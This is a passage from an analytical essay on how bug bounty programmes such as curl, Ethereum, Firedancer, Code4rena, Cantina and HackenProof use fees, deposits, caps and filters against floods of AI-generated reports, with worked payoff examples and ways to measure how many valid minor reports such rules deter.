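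The hunters' most serious complaints were about communication, including programmes that didn't respond and disputes over findings. A stricter rule could therefore attract some reporters if it shortens the queue, because maintainers such as curl's could reply faster with fewer reports to read.

Maintainers complained about bug bounty reports before AI-generated ones became common. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia's 2024 study of open-source maintainers who had used the bounty platform huntr found that the hardest problems were hunters who focused on money or CVE numbers, and the pressure to review their reports. Removing rewards addresses only the money motive, and the dispute over the dotted name shows how far someone may go for a CVE number alone.

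GitGuardian could not have proved that the leaked keys still worked without carrying out an attack, and neither money nor better tools can solve that problem. A company can avoid it by testing the keys itself, because it owns the systems they open.

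## Do deposits and fees spare small valid reports?

Several cryptocurrency projects and platforms now charge people to report a bug, which curl considered doing but rejected. Most of these charges are too small to deter a researcher who expects payment, even for a minor flaw. They are more likely to deter someone whose report is correct but who expects no payment. Whether she gets her money back depends on what the platform counts as a valid report.

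The bounty for Ethereum, a public network for digital money and contracts, has one of the strictest rules. Before submitting a report, a researcher must "burn" some ether, the network's currency, by permanently destroying it, and the Ethereum Foundation gives no refunds. In October 2026 the firm Jump Crypto adopted a similar fee for Firedancer, its software for running the Solana network. The fee is 1 SOL, or about $100, per report, according to 吳 (2026) in *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*.

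Three bounty platforms take deposits and return them in some cases. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets the deposit at $25 in the digital currency USDC. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, which uses $100 as its example, and HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements* let projects choose the amount. Code4rena's rule may not last long, because the platform announced in May 2026 that it was closing, according to BlockBeats' *Code4rena has announced its shutdown* (2026).

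| Rules | Amount | When the reporter loses the money | Valid minor report | Honest mistake | Exaggerated severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Foundation, August 2026 | "Small" | Always | Lost, though a low-severity finding can earn a reward | Lost | Lost |
| Firedancer, October 2026 | 1 SOL | Always | Lost, though a qualifying finding earns a reward | Lost | Lost |
| Code4rena, May 2026 | 25 USDC | The report is invalid or spam | Usually not accepted, because only high and critical findings qualify | Lost | Probably lost if the true severity is below high |
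| Cantina, December 2025 | Set by each project | Spam, low effort, AI-generated text, deliberate exaggeration or repeated abuse | Returned | Returned | Lost if deliberate |
| HackenProof, December 2026 | Set by each project | The project pays no reward, unless the report duplicates a valid one. Always lost in audits | Returned only if the project pays a reward | Lost | Lost unless the project still pays a reward |

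### True reports that earn nothing

HackenProof says it does not intend its charges to penalise valid research, but it considers a report valid only if the project has paid a bounty for it. A researcher who correctly reports a misleading error message would therefore lose the fee if the project fixed the message without paying her. GitGuardian would also have lost the fee on its reports of the leaked keys, since triagers closed them without payment.

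curl's early records give a sense of how many people such a rule could affect. If curl had charged $100 for each of its first 415 reports and refunded only the 64 that described vulnerabilities, it would have kept $35,100, assuming that everyone still filed. About $7,700 of that, more than a fifth, would have come from people who had found an ordinary bug.

Code4rena returns the deposit for valid reports and also for those labeled "wontfix", meaning the project has decided not to fix the problem. Most Code4rena bounties don't accept minor findings, so this refund rarely helps researchers whose findings are real but small. It mainly protects people who report a serious problem that the project chooses not to fix.

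Ethereum's bounty program pays for low-severity flaws, but an error as small as a wrong time zone doesn't qualify. One way to qualify is to show that a single message could bring down more than 0.01% of the network. The Ethereum Foundation excludes typographical errors and generally doesn't reward merely informative findings. Someone who burns a payment to report one of these will almost certainly lose money. She would do better to use the public trackers of Ethereum's software projects, where filing an ordinary bug is free.

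A researcher can also lose the fee because somebody else reported the same flaw first. She usually can't check beforehand, since projects keep unfixed vulnerabilities secret. HackenProof therefore refunds duplicates of valid reports, but Firedancer's fee applies to them too. 吳 reports that nearly half of the valid submissions were duplicates in a contest Jump Crypto ran in April and May 2026. If the same were true of the bounty, and duplicates earned nothing, a researcher who was sure her report was correct would have about an even chance of being paid. The reward would then have to be more than about $200 to justify a $100 fee.

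The reward can also depend on when a researcher reports a flaw. Under the Ethereum Foundation's *Program Bug Bounty*, low-severity findings in a coming upgrade called Glamsterdam earn nothing until the upgrade reaches the first of two test networks, although the usual submission rules still apply. Shortly afterwards, rewards double, so the same finding could earn up to $4,000. This gives the researcher a strong reason to wait, although somebody else may report the flaw or the developers may fix it first. Serious findings also earn more after the wait, but reporting them immediately still pays half the usual reward.

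### A $500 finding and a million-dollar guess

Ethereum pays up to $2,000 for a low-severity flaw and up to $1,000,000 for a critical one. Suppose one researcher has a 95% chance of earning $500 for a minor finding. Another has copied a claim of a critical flaw from an AI tool and has a one-in-1,000 chance of earning the full $1,000,000. The Ethereum Foundation's guidance gives no figure for its fee, so the table uses $100, which is about the same as Firedancer's. The table shows the results of the payoff formula for that fee and for a $100 deposit under Cantina's rules, with the same rewards.

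| Rule | Expected gain from the minor finding | Expected gain from the guess |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | +$475 | +$1,000 |
| Ethereum's fee alone | +$375 | +$900 |
| Ethereum's fee and its proof requirement | −$25 | −$100 |
| Cantina's deposit | +$475 | +$900 |

Ethereum's fee alone stops neither report. If the Foundation kept raising it, the minor finding would stop being worth submitting at $475, and the guess only at $1,000. Cantina's deposit costs the researcher with the minor finding nothing, because she gets it back even if the project rejects her report as an honest mistake. But the deposit doesn't stop the guess, even if Cantina always recognises it as a low-effort report and keeps the $100.

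Ethereum's proof requirement has much more effect than its fee. The Foundation discards any report without a reproducible demonstration, including copied claims with no evidence. For most flaws, the demonstration requires running a small private copy of the network or a standard test of how a transaction changes the network's records. If that takes a researcher with a minor report eight hours, and she values her time at $50 an hour, it costs her $400 and leaves her $25 short. The fee and the proof requirement together therefore stop both her report and the copied one.

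AI tools can write demonstrations too, so the person making the guess might try that next. A commenter on Cohen's post had seen this in a security competition for the CircuitDAO project, where judges went through hundreds of reports to find a few valid issues. In the commenter's experience, chatbots tend to produce simulations that are hard to follow or refute. The Ethereum Foundation won't accept tests of a piece of code in isolation, which should make it harder to produce a convincing fake.

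A $100 deposit works much better when the largest reward is smaller. If a critical flaw paid $5,000, a one-in-1,000 guess would be worth only $5. Cantina would have to recognise just over one such guess in 20 to make guessing unprofitable, and the author of the minor report would still risk nothing. A $100 fee would also stop the guess, but it would stop reports of any finding worth less than $100 too.

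Cantina's rule depends on telling careless reports from honest ones. Small corrections may be easy to misjudge, because a correct report of a trivial bug might need only three lines, which can look like low effort. Cantina also says that AI-generated submissions lose the deposit and that valid reports get it back, so it isn't clear what would happen to an accurate report written by an AI tool. This ambiguity mattered less in 2025, when most of the AI-written reports sent to curl were wrong, than it did after those reports improved.

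The penalty for exaggeration is better targeted. Cantina keeps the deposit if a researcher deliberately inflates the severity, for example by calling an informational issue "critical". Someone with a minor finding can avoid the penalty by describing the finding accurately, which takes no extra work. The rule also makes triage easier, because the project can rely more on the severity researchers claim.

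### Cohen's case for charging and curl's reply

Cohen doesn't mind people using AI to look for bugs. He assumes that even those who send his company mostly bogus reports have put real work into their tools and are sometimes right, but he objects to the company bearing the whole burden when they are wrong. When people searched by hand, thinking up an attack took much more work than checking it, so few reports had only a 1% chance of being right. Answering the company's questions afterwards also took the researcher time. AI has removed both natural deterrents, and Cohen wants his $100 deposit, with its generous refunds, to replace them.

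Stenberg had heard similar suggestions by January 2026, when he announced the end of curl's bounty. He thought charging people to report was worse than dropping the rewards. Taking payments from around the world is complicated, and handling charge-backs, refunds and complaints would create more work for a team that was trying to reduce it. A charge would also keep some people from reporting, including a few with legitimate findings.

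Payments are less of a problem for the platforms that already charge, because they take cryptocurrency. Banks and card companies can't reverse those payments, and many of the platforms' researchers already hold digital currency because they earn their rewards in it. A curl user who has noticed one bug may not hold any. To file a report with Code4rena, she would need a digital wallet containing 25 USDC and enough ether for the network's transaction fee. Setting that up could easily take longer than describing the bug, and refunding the deposit wouldn't make up for that time.

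Refunds are harder to settle because someone has to decide who reported in good faith. Cohen suggests that if this causes too many arguments, the company could replace the deposit with a fee that it returns only when it chooses. That would avoid most of the disputes Stenberg worried about. But a newcomer with one small correction could not predict whether the company would return the fee, and a cautious one would assume the money was lost.

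Burning the payment addresses a different weakness in Cohen's plan, since neither a swindler with a fake project nor a real company can profit from money that nobody can recover. But the burned money can't help pay the engineers who check the reports, and the project can't refund someone who made an honest mistake.

curl's later experience doesn't settle the argument, because its reports improved mainly thanks to better AI tools. A deposit might still have helped during the flood of bad reports in 2025. Stenberg himself left the possibility open, writing "Maybe we need to do this later anyway".

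HackenProof lets a researcher in its top 100 who finds an urgent problem ask for credit to cover the fee for reporting it. This helps a leading researcher whose account has run out of money, but not an unknown person with a small finding, who is much more likely to be put off by the fee.

### Paying to contest a rejection

A researcher whose report is wrongly rejected may have to risk more money to challenge the decision. An older version of Code4rena's rules, preserved in a copy from September 2025, required her to deposit $400 for each finding she wanted a judge to review. She got the money back only if the judge ruled that the flaw was valid and of high or critical severity. A final appeal to three judges cost $1,200, refundable on the same condition.

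The $400 deposit was flat, so it discouraged appeals over small rewards the most. To break even, a researcher needed an 80% chance of winning if the reward was $100, about 29% if it was $1,000 and less than 1% if it was $50,000. If her finding was real but only of medium severity, she would lose the appeal and the $400 however good her evidence was.

Projects sometimes had to pay too. If the judge sided with the researcher, Code4rena charged the project the $400. If the project had not replied to her report within a week, it had to put down $1,000 for the appeal. These charges gave projects a reason to answer promptly and avoid careless rejections, which would have helped even researchers who never appealed.

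Code4rena's newer rules, from May 2026, mention no charge for an appeal. But the project must give permission before Code4rena selects the judges, which seems to let the project block a challenge to its own decision. Reports also close automatically if the project doesn't respond within 14 days, and the rules don't specify whether the researcher then gets her deposit back. A free appeal is better for someone with a small claim, if the project allows it.

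### Have the charges reduced spam?

None of these five bounties appears to have published data on the number, validity and severity of its reports both before and after it began charging. Their rules therefore show what the charges are meant to do, but not whether they work or how many small valid reports they deter.

Firedancer has the most detailed figures from before a charge was introduced. In its spring contest, 162 researchers sent 809 reports, which contained 127 distinct security problems, and the backlog peaked at 299. At $100 a report, the researchers would have paid about $80,900, or an average of roughly $500 each. 吳 reports that Jump Crypto's engineers spent so long on invalid submissions that they were late fixing important bugs.

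Even if Jump Crypto publishes new figures, the effect of the fee will be hard to isolate. The contest had a $1 million prize fund, so it may have attracted more people than an ordinary bounty does. Jump Crypto also limited reports to 3,000 characters and doubled its standard rewards until 20 November. It tripled them for flaws in Alpenglow, Solana's new voting system.

The doubled rewards could have hidden the fee's effect on minor findings. Suppose a researcher has a 95% chance of earning a standard reward of $150. She could expect $142.50 without the fee and $185 with the fee and the doubled reward, so the combination would give her more reason to file. Once the reward returned to normal, she could expect only $42.50, and she might decide the report wasn't worth an hour's work.

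Ethereum's fee has not brought its queue under control. In May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned, on the form that collects the fee, that a large increase in reports would delay replies by several days. In October the Foundation was still asking researchers on its bounty page to allow up to a week because AI submissions had grown. The queue might have been longer without the fee, but the Foundation has not published the numbers needed to tell.

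## How can the cost be set, and how would anyone know it is too high?

A participation cost pays for itself if the reports it keeps out are worth less than the work of checking them. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports in a month and spends $40 checking each one. Of these, 850 are invalid, 130 are valid but minor, and 20 are valid and severe. After paying rewards, the company gains $10,000 from each severe report and $150 from each minor one. It then introduces a flat fee and gives the proceeds to charity. The next month it receives 170 invalid reports, 39 minor ones and 19 severe ones.

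| | No fee | Flat fee | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of severe reports | $200,000 | $190,000 | −$10,000 |
| Value of minor reports | $19,500 | $5,850 | −$13,650 |
| Cost of checking | $40,000 | $9,120 | −$30,880 |
| Net value | $179,500 | $186,730 | +$7,230 |

The 772 missing reports were worth about $31 each on average, less than the $40 cost of checking one. If a minor report were worth more than about $229, that average would exceed $40 and the fee would do more harm than good. Losing one more severe report would also turn the gain of $7,230 into a loss of $2,730.

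A fee can be better than no fee and still be too high. Suppose half the fee would have left 300 invalid reports, 100 minor ones and all 20 severe ones. The net value would be $198,200, or $11,470 more than with the full fee. The first half of the fee removes 580 reports worth about $8 each, and the second half removes another 192 worth about $100 each. A company that raises its fee in steps can compare the value of the reports lost at each step with the cost of checking them, and stop before it turns away reports worth more than $40.

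### Stakes, refunds and a side door

A deposit that grows with the claimed severity favors accurate claims, as shown earlier, but it requires the largest deposits from people with severe findings. An overseer can scale the required proof in the same way. Code4rena ran contests in which researchers searched a project's code for flaws. Its rules are useful mainly as an example, because Code4rena planned to close after finishing its remaining contests, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown*. For contests on Ethereum-style code, Code4rena's *Submission guidelines* normally require a working demonstration of any finding claimed to be high or medium risk, but not of a low-risk one. Judges also mark down people who present a low-risk issue as more serious.

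Refunding deposits for honest mistakes protects careful reporters, but the overseer has to distinguish those mistakes from careless ones. If it judges half of all careless reports to be honest, it returns half the deposits it meant to keep. It would then have to double the deposit to deter the same careless guesses, and an honest reporter whom it misjudged would lose twice as much.

The company could also keep the fee for severe claims and open a free channel for minor ones. curl, which charged no fee, made a similar split when it moved its less severe reports to a public tracker. Suppose the free channel attracts all 130 minor reports and 300 invalid ones, and each costs $5 to check because nobody treats them as urgent. Including the 170 invalid and 19 severe reports in the paid channel, the net value is $199,790. Charging everyone would be better only if the free channel received more than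 about 2,900 invalid reports.

The result depends heavily on the $5 cost of checking a report in the free channel. If each check cost the full $40, the company would spend $17,200 on 430 reports and gain $19,500 from the 130 valid ones. The remaining $2,300 is less than the $4,290 it makes from minor reports under the fee, so opening the channel would leave it worse off.

### One report for all the small findings

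Code4rena asked each researcher to put all of her low-risk findings into a single "QA report" (quality assurance). Grouping saves checking time if much of the work comes from opening, answering and closing a report. If that work costs $30 per report and checking each finding costs another $10, five findings cost $200 to check in separate reports and $80 in one.

It also spreads any charge over several findings. The wrong time zone in the earlier example had an expected reward of $9.50, so nobody would pay $25 to report it. Three such findings in one report would be worth $28.50, enough to cover the fee.

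Grouping doesn't help someone who has noticed only one problem, and Code4rena's version also discouraged early filing. Each person could file one QA report per contest and edit it for two hours, so they couldn't add a small flaw they found later. The guidelines advised researchers to collect everything before filing, so the project might not hear about the first small error until shortly before the deadline.

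The rewards also favoured long lists. Judges compared QA reports for quality and thoroughness. Zellic, the security firm that owns Code4rena, described a standard contest in which 4% of the prize money went to the three best QA reports. In a $100,000 contest, three people would share $4,000 and everyone else would get nothing for their minor findings. A researcher with only one correct finding had little chance of a prize, so researchers had a reason to add more findings, even trivial ones. Code4rena tried to limit this by discouraging purely informational findings.

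### Caps that loosen with a good record

A cap on the number of reports need not be permanent. Code4rena raised it for researchers with a higher "signal", which is the share of a person's high- and medium-risk submissions that judges accepted. Code4rena's *Signal metrics* lists these limits:

| Signal | Submissions per contest | With verified identity and tax details |
|---|---|---|
| None yet, or below 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
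| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.4 or more | 10 | Unlimited |

A researcher had no signal until she had made three high- or medium-risk submissions in completed contests. Because she was limited to one submission per contest, that took at least three contests. If judges accepted one of the three, her signal was 0.33 and her limit rose to two submissions per contest. If they accepted two, her signal was 0.67 and her limit rose to ten.

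QA reports counted towards a newcomer's limit but did not help raise it. A newcomer who found only minor flaws was no worse off, since she could still file the one QA report the rules allowed per contest. The cap hurt a newcomer who found one serious flaw and several small ones, because she had to choose between them. The serious flaw could win more money and count towards her signal, so the small ones would usually go unreported. This was largely intentional, since Code4rena's *Submission limits* explains that the caps should steer newcomers towards their "highest-risk, highest-quality findings".

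An overseer can avoid this by letting small findings count towards a good record. Under GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026), seven low-severity findings are one way into the better-paid tier. Code4rena could also have left QA reports out of the cap, since each person was already limited to one.

Caps encourage people to open more accounts. Immunefi bans all of a researcher's accounts if she uses several to get around its limits. Code4rena offers higher limits to researchers who verify their identity, which makes extra accounts less useful, but an honest newcomer must provide tax documents before she can file a second report.

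### Filtering after people submit

A filter screens reports after people have written them, so it doesn't make filing any harder. Suppose the company drops its fee and uses software that discards 80% of invalid reports and, by mistake, 10% of minor valid ones. The company would then check 170 invalid reports, 117 minor ones and 20 severe ones, for a net value of $205,270 before paying for the software.

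The filter has to be very accurate on severe reports. Wrongly discarding one would leave a net value of $195,310, still better than the fee, but discarding two would reduce it to $185,350, slightly worse than the fee. A filter that wrongly rejects many reports would also discourage people from filing, as a fee does.

Code4rena also reduced the number of reports by running V12, Zellic's AI auditing tool, on the code in every contest. It usually published the results within two days, and researchers could earn nothing for the same findings. The project loses no corrections this way, because it already has them from V12. But a researcher who found a flaw on the first day, before the results appeared, did correct work for no reward.

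### Planting small errors

The company in the example can count everything except the reports it never receives. To estimate those, it can plant errors and see how many people report them.

Magnus did this on Wikipedia by adding small false claims to biographies of philosophers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (2008) reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of the claims within 48 hours, with a median response time of two and a quarter hours. Corrections took about twice as long on less prominent articles. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) repeated the study and found similar results.

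These figures probably overstate how many old errors get corrected. Many Wikipedia volunteers watch new edits, and one who catches a bad edit may look through the same person's other changes. A wrong year that has been on the bridge's page since 2009 doesn't get that kind of attention.

The share of planted errors that people report depends on both how many they notice and how many of those they choose to report. To isolate the effect of the participation cost, an overseer would have to plant similar errors in two places, one where reporting is free and one where it carries the usual cost. The overseer would need to plant many errors, because if people reported eight of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Planted errors can also mislead readers, so they need to be harmless, and somebody has to remove the ones that nobody reports.

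AI reviewers are easier to test because no reader has to see the altered text. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers from eight fields. OpenAIReview, an open-source program from a lab in Chicago, performed best when running on GPT-5.5. It caught 71.6% of the errors overall and 85.2% of those in experimental design, but only 47.3% of "surface" errors, such as a flipped sign or a changed number.

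Review programs that give only their most important comments caught far fewer errors. Using the same DeepSeek model, OpenAIReview caught 55.8% of the errors, while "coarse" caught 20.7%. Nguyen and colleagues think this is probably because "coarse" tries to select the five to ten comments that matter most. But short lists can't be the whole explanation, because a single plain prompt to the same model caught 31.0%, even though the prompt averaged fewer than four comments per paper in another test.

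Correcting a surface error is not always a small correction, since a flipped sign can ruin a proof. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately excluded planted errors that readers could take for typos, so a company that wants to know whether its reviewer still reports trivial mistakes would have to plant some itself.

### Waiving the cost for a random group

The most direct way to measure lost reports is to remove the cost for a random group of people and compare them with everyone else. If the company in the example waived its fee for a tenth of potential reporters, it could expect about 13 minor valid reports from them and 35 from the other nine-tenths. Scaled up to everyone, that is 130 reports without the fee and 39 with it. The waiver would bring in about 77 extra reports, which would cost roughly $3,100 to check.

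*To sign up or not to sign up*, a controlled study of a citizen-science website, compared compulsory and optional registration. When registration was optional, 62% more visitors contributed, and data quality did not fall. Compulsory registration therefore kept out about 38% of the people who would otherwise have contributed.

Such an experiment can also test when to ask people to register. In the Wikipedia trial that cut unregistered editing by about a quarter, people saw the invitation as soon as they clicked "edit". Another group saw it only after finishing an edit (Walling, 2014). Few of them registered, but the number of unregistered edits didn't fall.

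The Wikimedia Foundation has since run larger experiments on its editing software. Neisler (2024), in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, studied a prompt that asks inexperienced editors for a source when they add more than 50 characters without one. They can decline and give a reason. Half of the contributors on 11 Wikipedias could see the prompt and half could not. The share of new material that volunteers reverted fell by 8.6%, and the share that had a new source and was not reverted rose from 19% to 42%.

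Some people gave up when they saw the prompt. Completed edits fell by 10% overall, but by 24.3% on phones and only 3.1% on desktop computers. People on phones finished about 56 of every 100 edits without the prompt and 42 with it. The prompt may be harder to deal with on a small screen, where finding and pasting a source takes longer.

The group that could see the prompt published 10,072 edits with new material, compared with 10,875 in the other group. The prompt also reduced the number of edits that survived, unless volunteers reverted nearly half of the second group's edits. A few very active people could account for part of the gap. With the prompt, the Foundation got better-sourced material but somewhat less of it.

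The 50-character rule protects small corrections, unlike Stack Exchange's six-character minimum, which blocks them. A reader who changes 1957 to 1975 never sees the prompt. Wikimedia Foundation staff pointed out that completion did not change significantly across all the edits people began, because few of them triggered the prompt. An overall average can therefore hide a large drop in completion among the people who see the prompt.

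For later prompts, the Wikimedia Foundation decided in advance how large a loss it would accept. It planned to pause the rollout of Tone Check, which asks people to revise their wording, if edit completion fell by 20% or more where the prompt appeared. If only people who saw many prompts gave up, it would limit the number of prompts instead. It set the same 20% threshold for Paste Check, a prompt about pasted text. By this standard, the 2024 test of the request for sources would have passed overall but failed on phones. When the Foundation repeated that test in late 2025, it found only a slight drop in completed edits.

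Random waivers work well on a wiki because the software can show them to somebody who has just clicked "edit". A bug bounty has more difficulty reaching the people its fee has deterred. Someone who read about the fee last year and gave up will not learn that the company has waived it for her. If she does hear, she may submit every report she has held back, which would make the fee look more harmful than it is in a normal month.

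### Reading the discards and counting by severity

A filter leaves a pile of rejected reports that the company can sample. In the example, it discards 693 reports, of which 13 are minor and valid. Checking a random 100 would cost $4,000 and turn up about two valid ones. If the sample contained none, there could still be about 20 valid reports in the pile, so the company would have to repeat the check over several months. A fee leaves no rejected reports to sample, so when a filter and a fee lose the same number of good reports, the filter is safer because somebody can discover the loss.

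Nguyen and colleagues opened OpenAIReview to the public and sorted the 283 comments that users had voted down, using a language model to label them and checking some of the labels by hand. About 39% were false alarms. Another 17% were valid but trivial, and 22% were correct points that the paper's author had dismissed. So about two in five of the downvoted comments were correct. Training the program to avoid everything users disliked would also train it to leave out small corrections.

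The company should also count valid reports separately for each level of severity. The fee in the example cuts valid severe reports by 5% and valid minor ones by 70%, yet it looks like a clear success if the company tracks only the overall share of valid reports, which rises from 15% to 25%. curl's maintainers record ordinary bugs separately from vulnerabilities, and without those records nobody would know that small correct reports multiplied after the rewards ended. Code4rena's signal excludes low-risk findings, so a new rule could stop all of them without changing anyone's score.

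### A test that doesn't require counting breaches

Oyama and colleagues suggest a way for a company to judge a rule from figures it mostly has already. The rule helped if

savings > damage per severe bug × drop in valid severe reports

The savings are what the company no longer spends on checking and bounties. The right-hand side is the damage if attackers found and exploited every bug that researchers no longer report, so the real damage can't be higher. If the savings exceed this figure, the rule must have helped. If they don't, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may have missed most of those bugs.

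This avoids waiting for breaches. In Oyama and colleagues' base case, detecting the drop in reports takes 13 events, while detecting the rise in breaches takes 112. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real change. They match a standard formula if they count only events in the period that had fewer, in which case the company would need about 33 reports before the rule and 13 after it.

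At the model's rates, the difference is much larger when measured in time. Before the rule, the company receives 9.25 reports and suffers 0.058 breaches per period. If a period is a month, 13 reports arrive within about four months of the change, while 112 breaches would take about 160 years to record.

In the base case, reports drop by about 60%, which is easy to detect. In the month of 1,000 reports, severe reports fall only from 20 to 19. If that count reflects the true loss, the fee easily passes the test, since it saves $30,880 on checking and the missing report costs at most $10,000. But 20 severe reports a month would vary by four or five through chance. Even after a year of 19 a month, the true loss could be as high as 4.5 a month, or $45,000, so the company couldn't be confident that the fee had passed.

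The company also has to know that the rule caused the drop. Reports to curl rose after it ended its rewards, mostly because AI tools had improved, but a before-and-after comparison would have suggested that ending the rewards attracted them. Comparing against a randomly chosen group that doesn't face the rule avoids this problem.

Attackers have no use for minor errors, so these errors harm only the users who run into them. The company can account for this by multiplying the harm per minor error by the drop in minor reports and adding the result to the right-hand side of the test. With 91 missing reports at $150 each, the total rises to $23,650, still below the savings of $30,880. The fee fails the test if the harm exceeds about $229 per error.

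The drop in minor reports is much easier to detect. By the same formula, a fall from 130 to 39 a month would be detectable after about seven minor reports, which would arrive in under a week. A company that tracks minor reports would notice that its fee was keeping people away long before it could learn anything from severe ones, provided it records the minor ones as valid. If it closes them as "informative" along with the worthless ones, the drop will look like a reduction in spam.

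The harm from a small error is harder to estimate because it is less visible than a breach. The $150 figure is a judgment, and a company that wants to keep its fee has a reason to choose a low number. The company could check the figure against what it would pay a proofreader or tester to find the same error.

The guarantee behind the test can also fail for minor errors, because it relies on their total harm being no greater than the sum of their separate harms. In the earlier calculation with 100 dependent steps, correcting every step was worth much more than the separate corrections added together. A company that valued those corrections one at a time could approve a rule whose harm exceeded its savings, so it would have to estimate the harm of losing them all together.
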